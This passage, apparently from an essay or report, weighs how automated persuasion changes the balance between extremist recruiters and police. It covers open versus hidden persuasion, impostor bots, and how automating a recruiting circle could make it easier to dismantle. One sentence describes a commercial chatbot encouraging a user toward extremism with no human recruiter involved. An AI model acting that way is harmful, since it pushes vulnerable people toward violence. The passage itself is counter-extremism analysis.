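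Police and prevention workers have some advantages over recruiters, since they can use the best models without fighting the safeguards, ask platforms for help, and keep the same accounts for years. Acting openly may be less of a disadvantage than it seems, because open persuasion worked far better than hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But those participants had agreed to take part, whereas the people ISD contacted left when they learned why it was writing.

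The balance therefore depends on what the group wants. For a secret group that admits members, the risk from cheap impostors outweighs the benefit of cheap conversation. A group that only incites others to act faces little risk from impostors, though one may report its bot. When a commercial chatbot encourages someone toward extremism with no recruiter involved, impostors have nobody to find, and the company running the chatbot is better placed to act than the police.

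Automation could also make a recruiting campaign easier to break up. Alex's circle used several dozen accounts, and losing any one person would not have ended it. If one operator ran the whole circle with software, a single arrest could shut down every account, unless he had already given the software to others.
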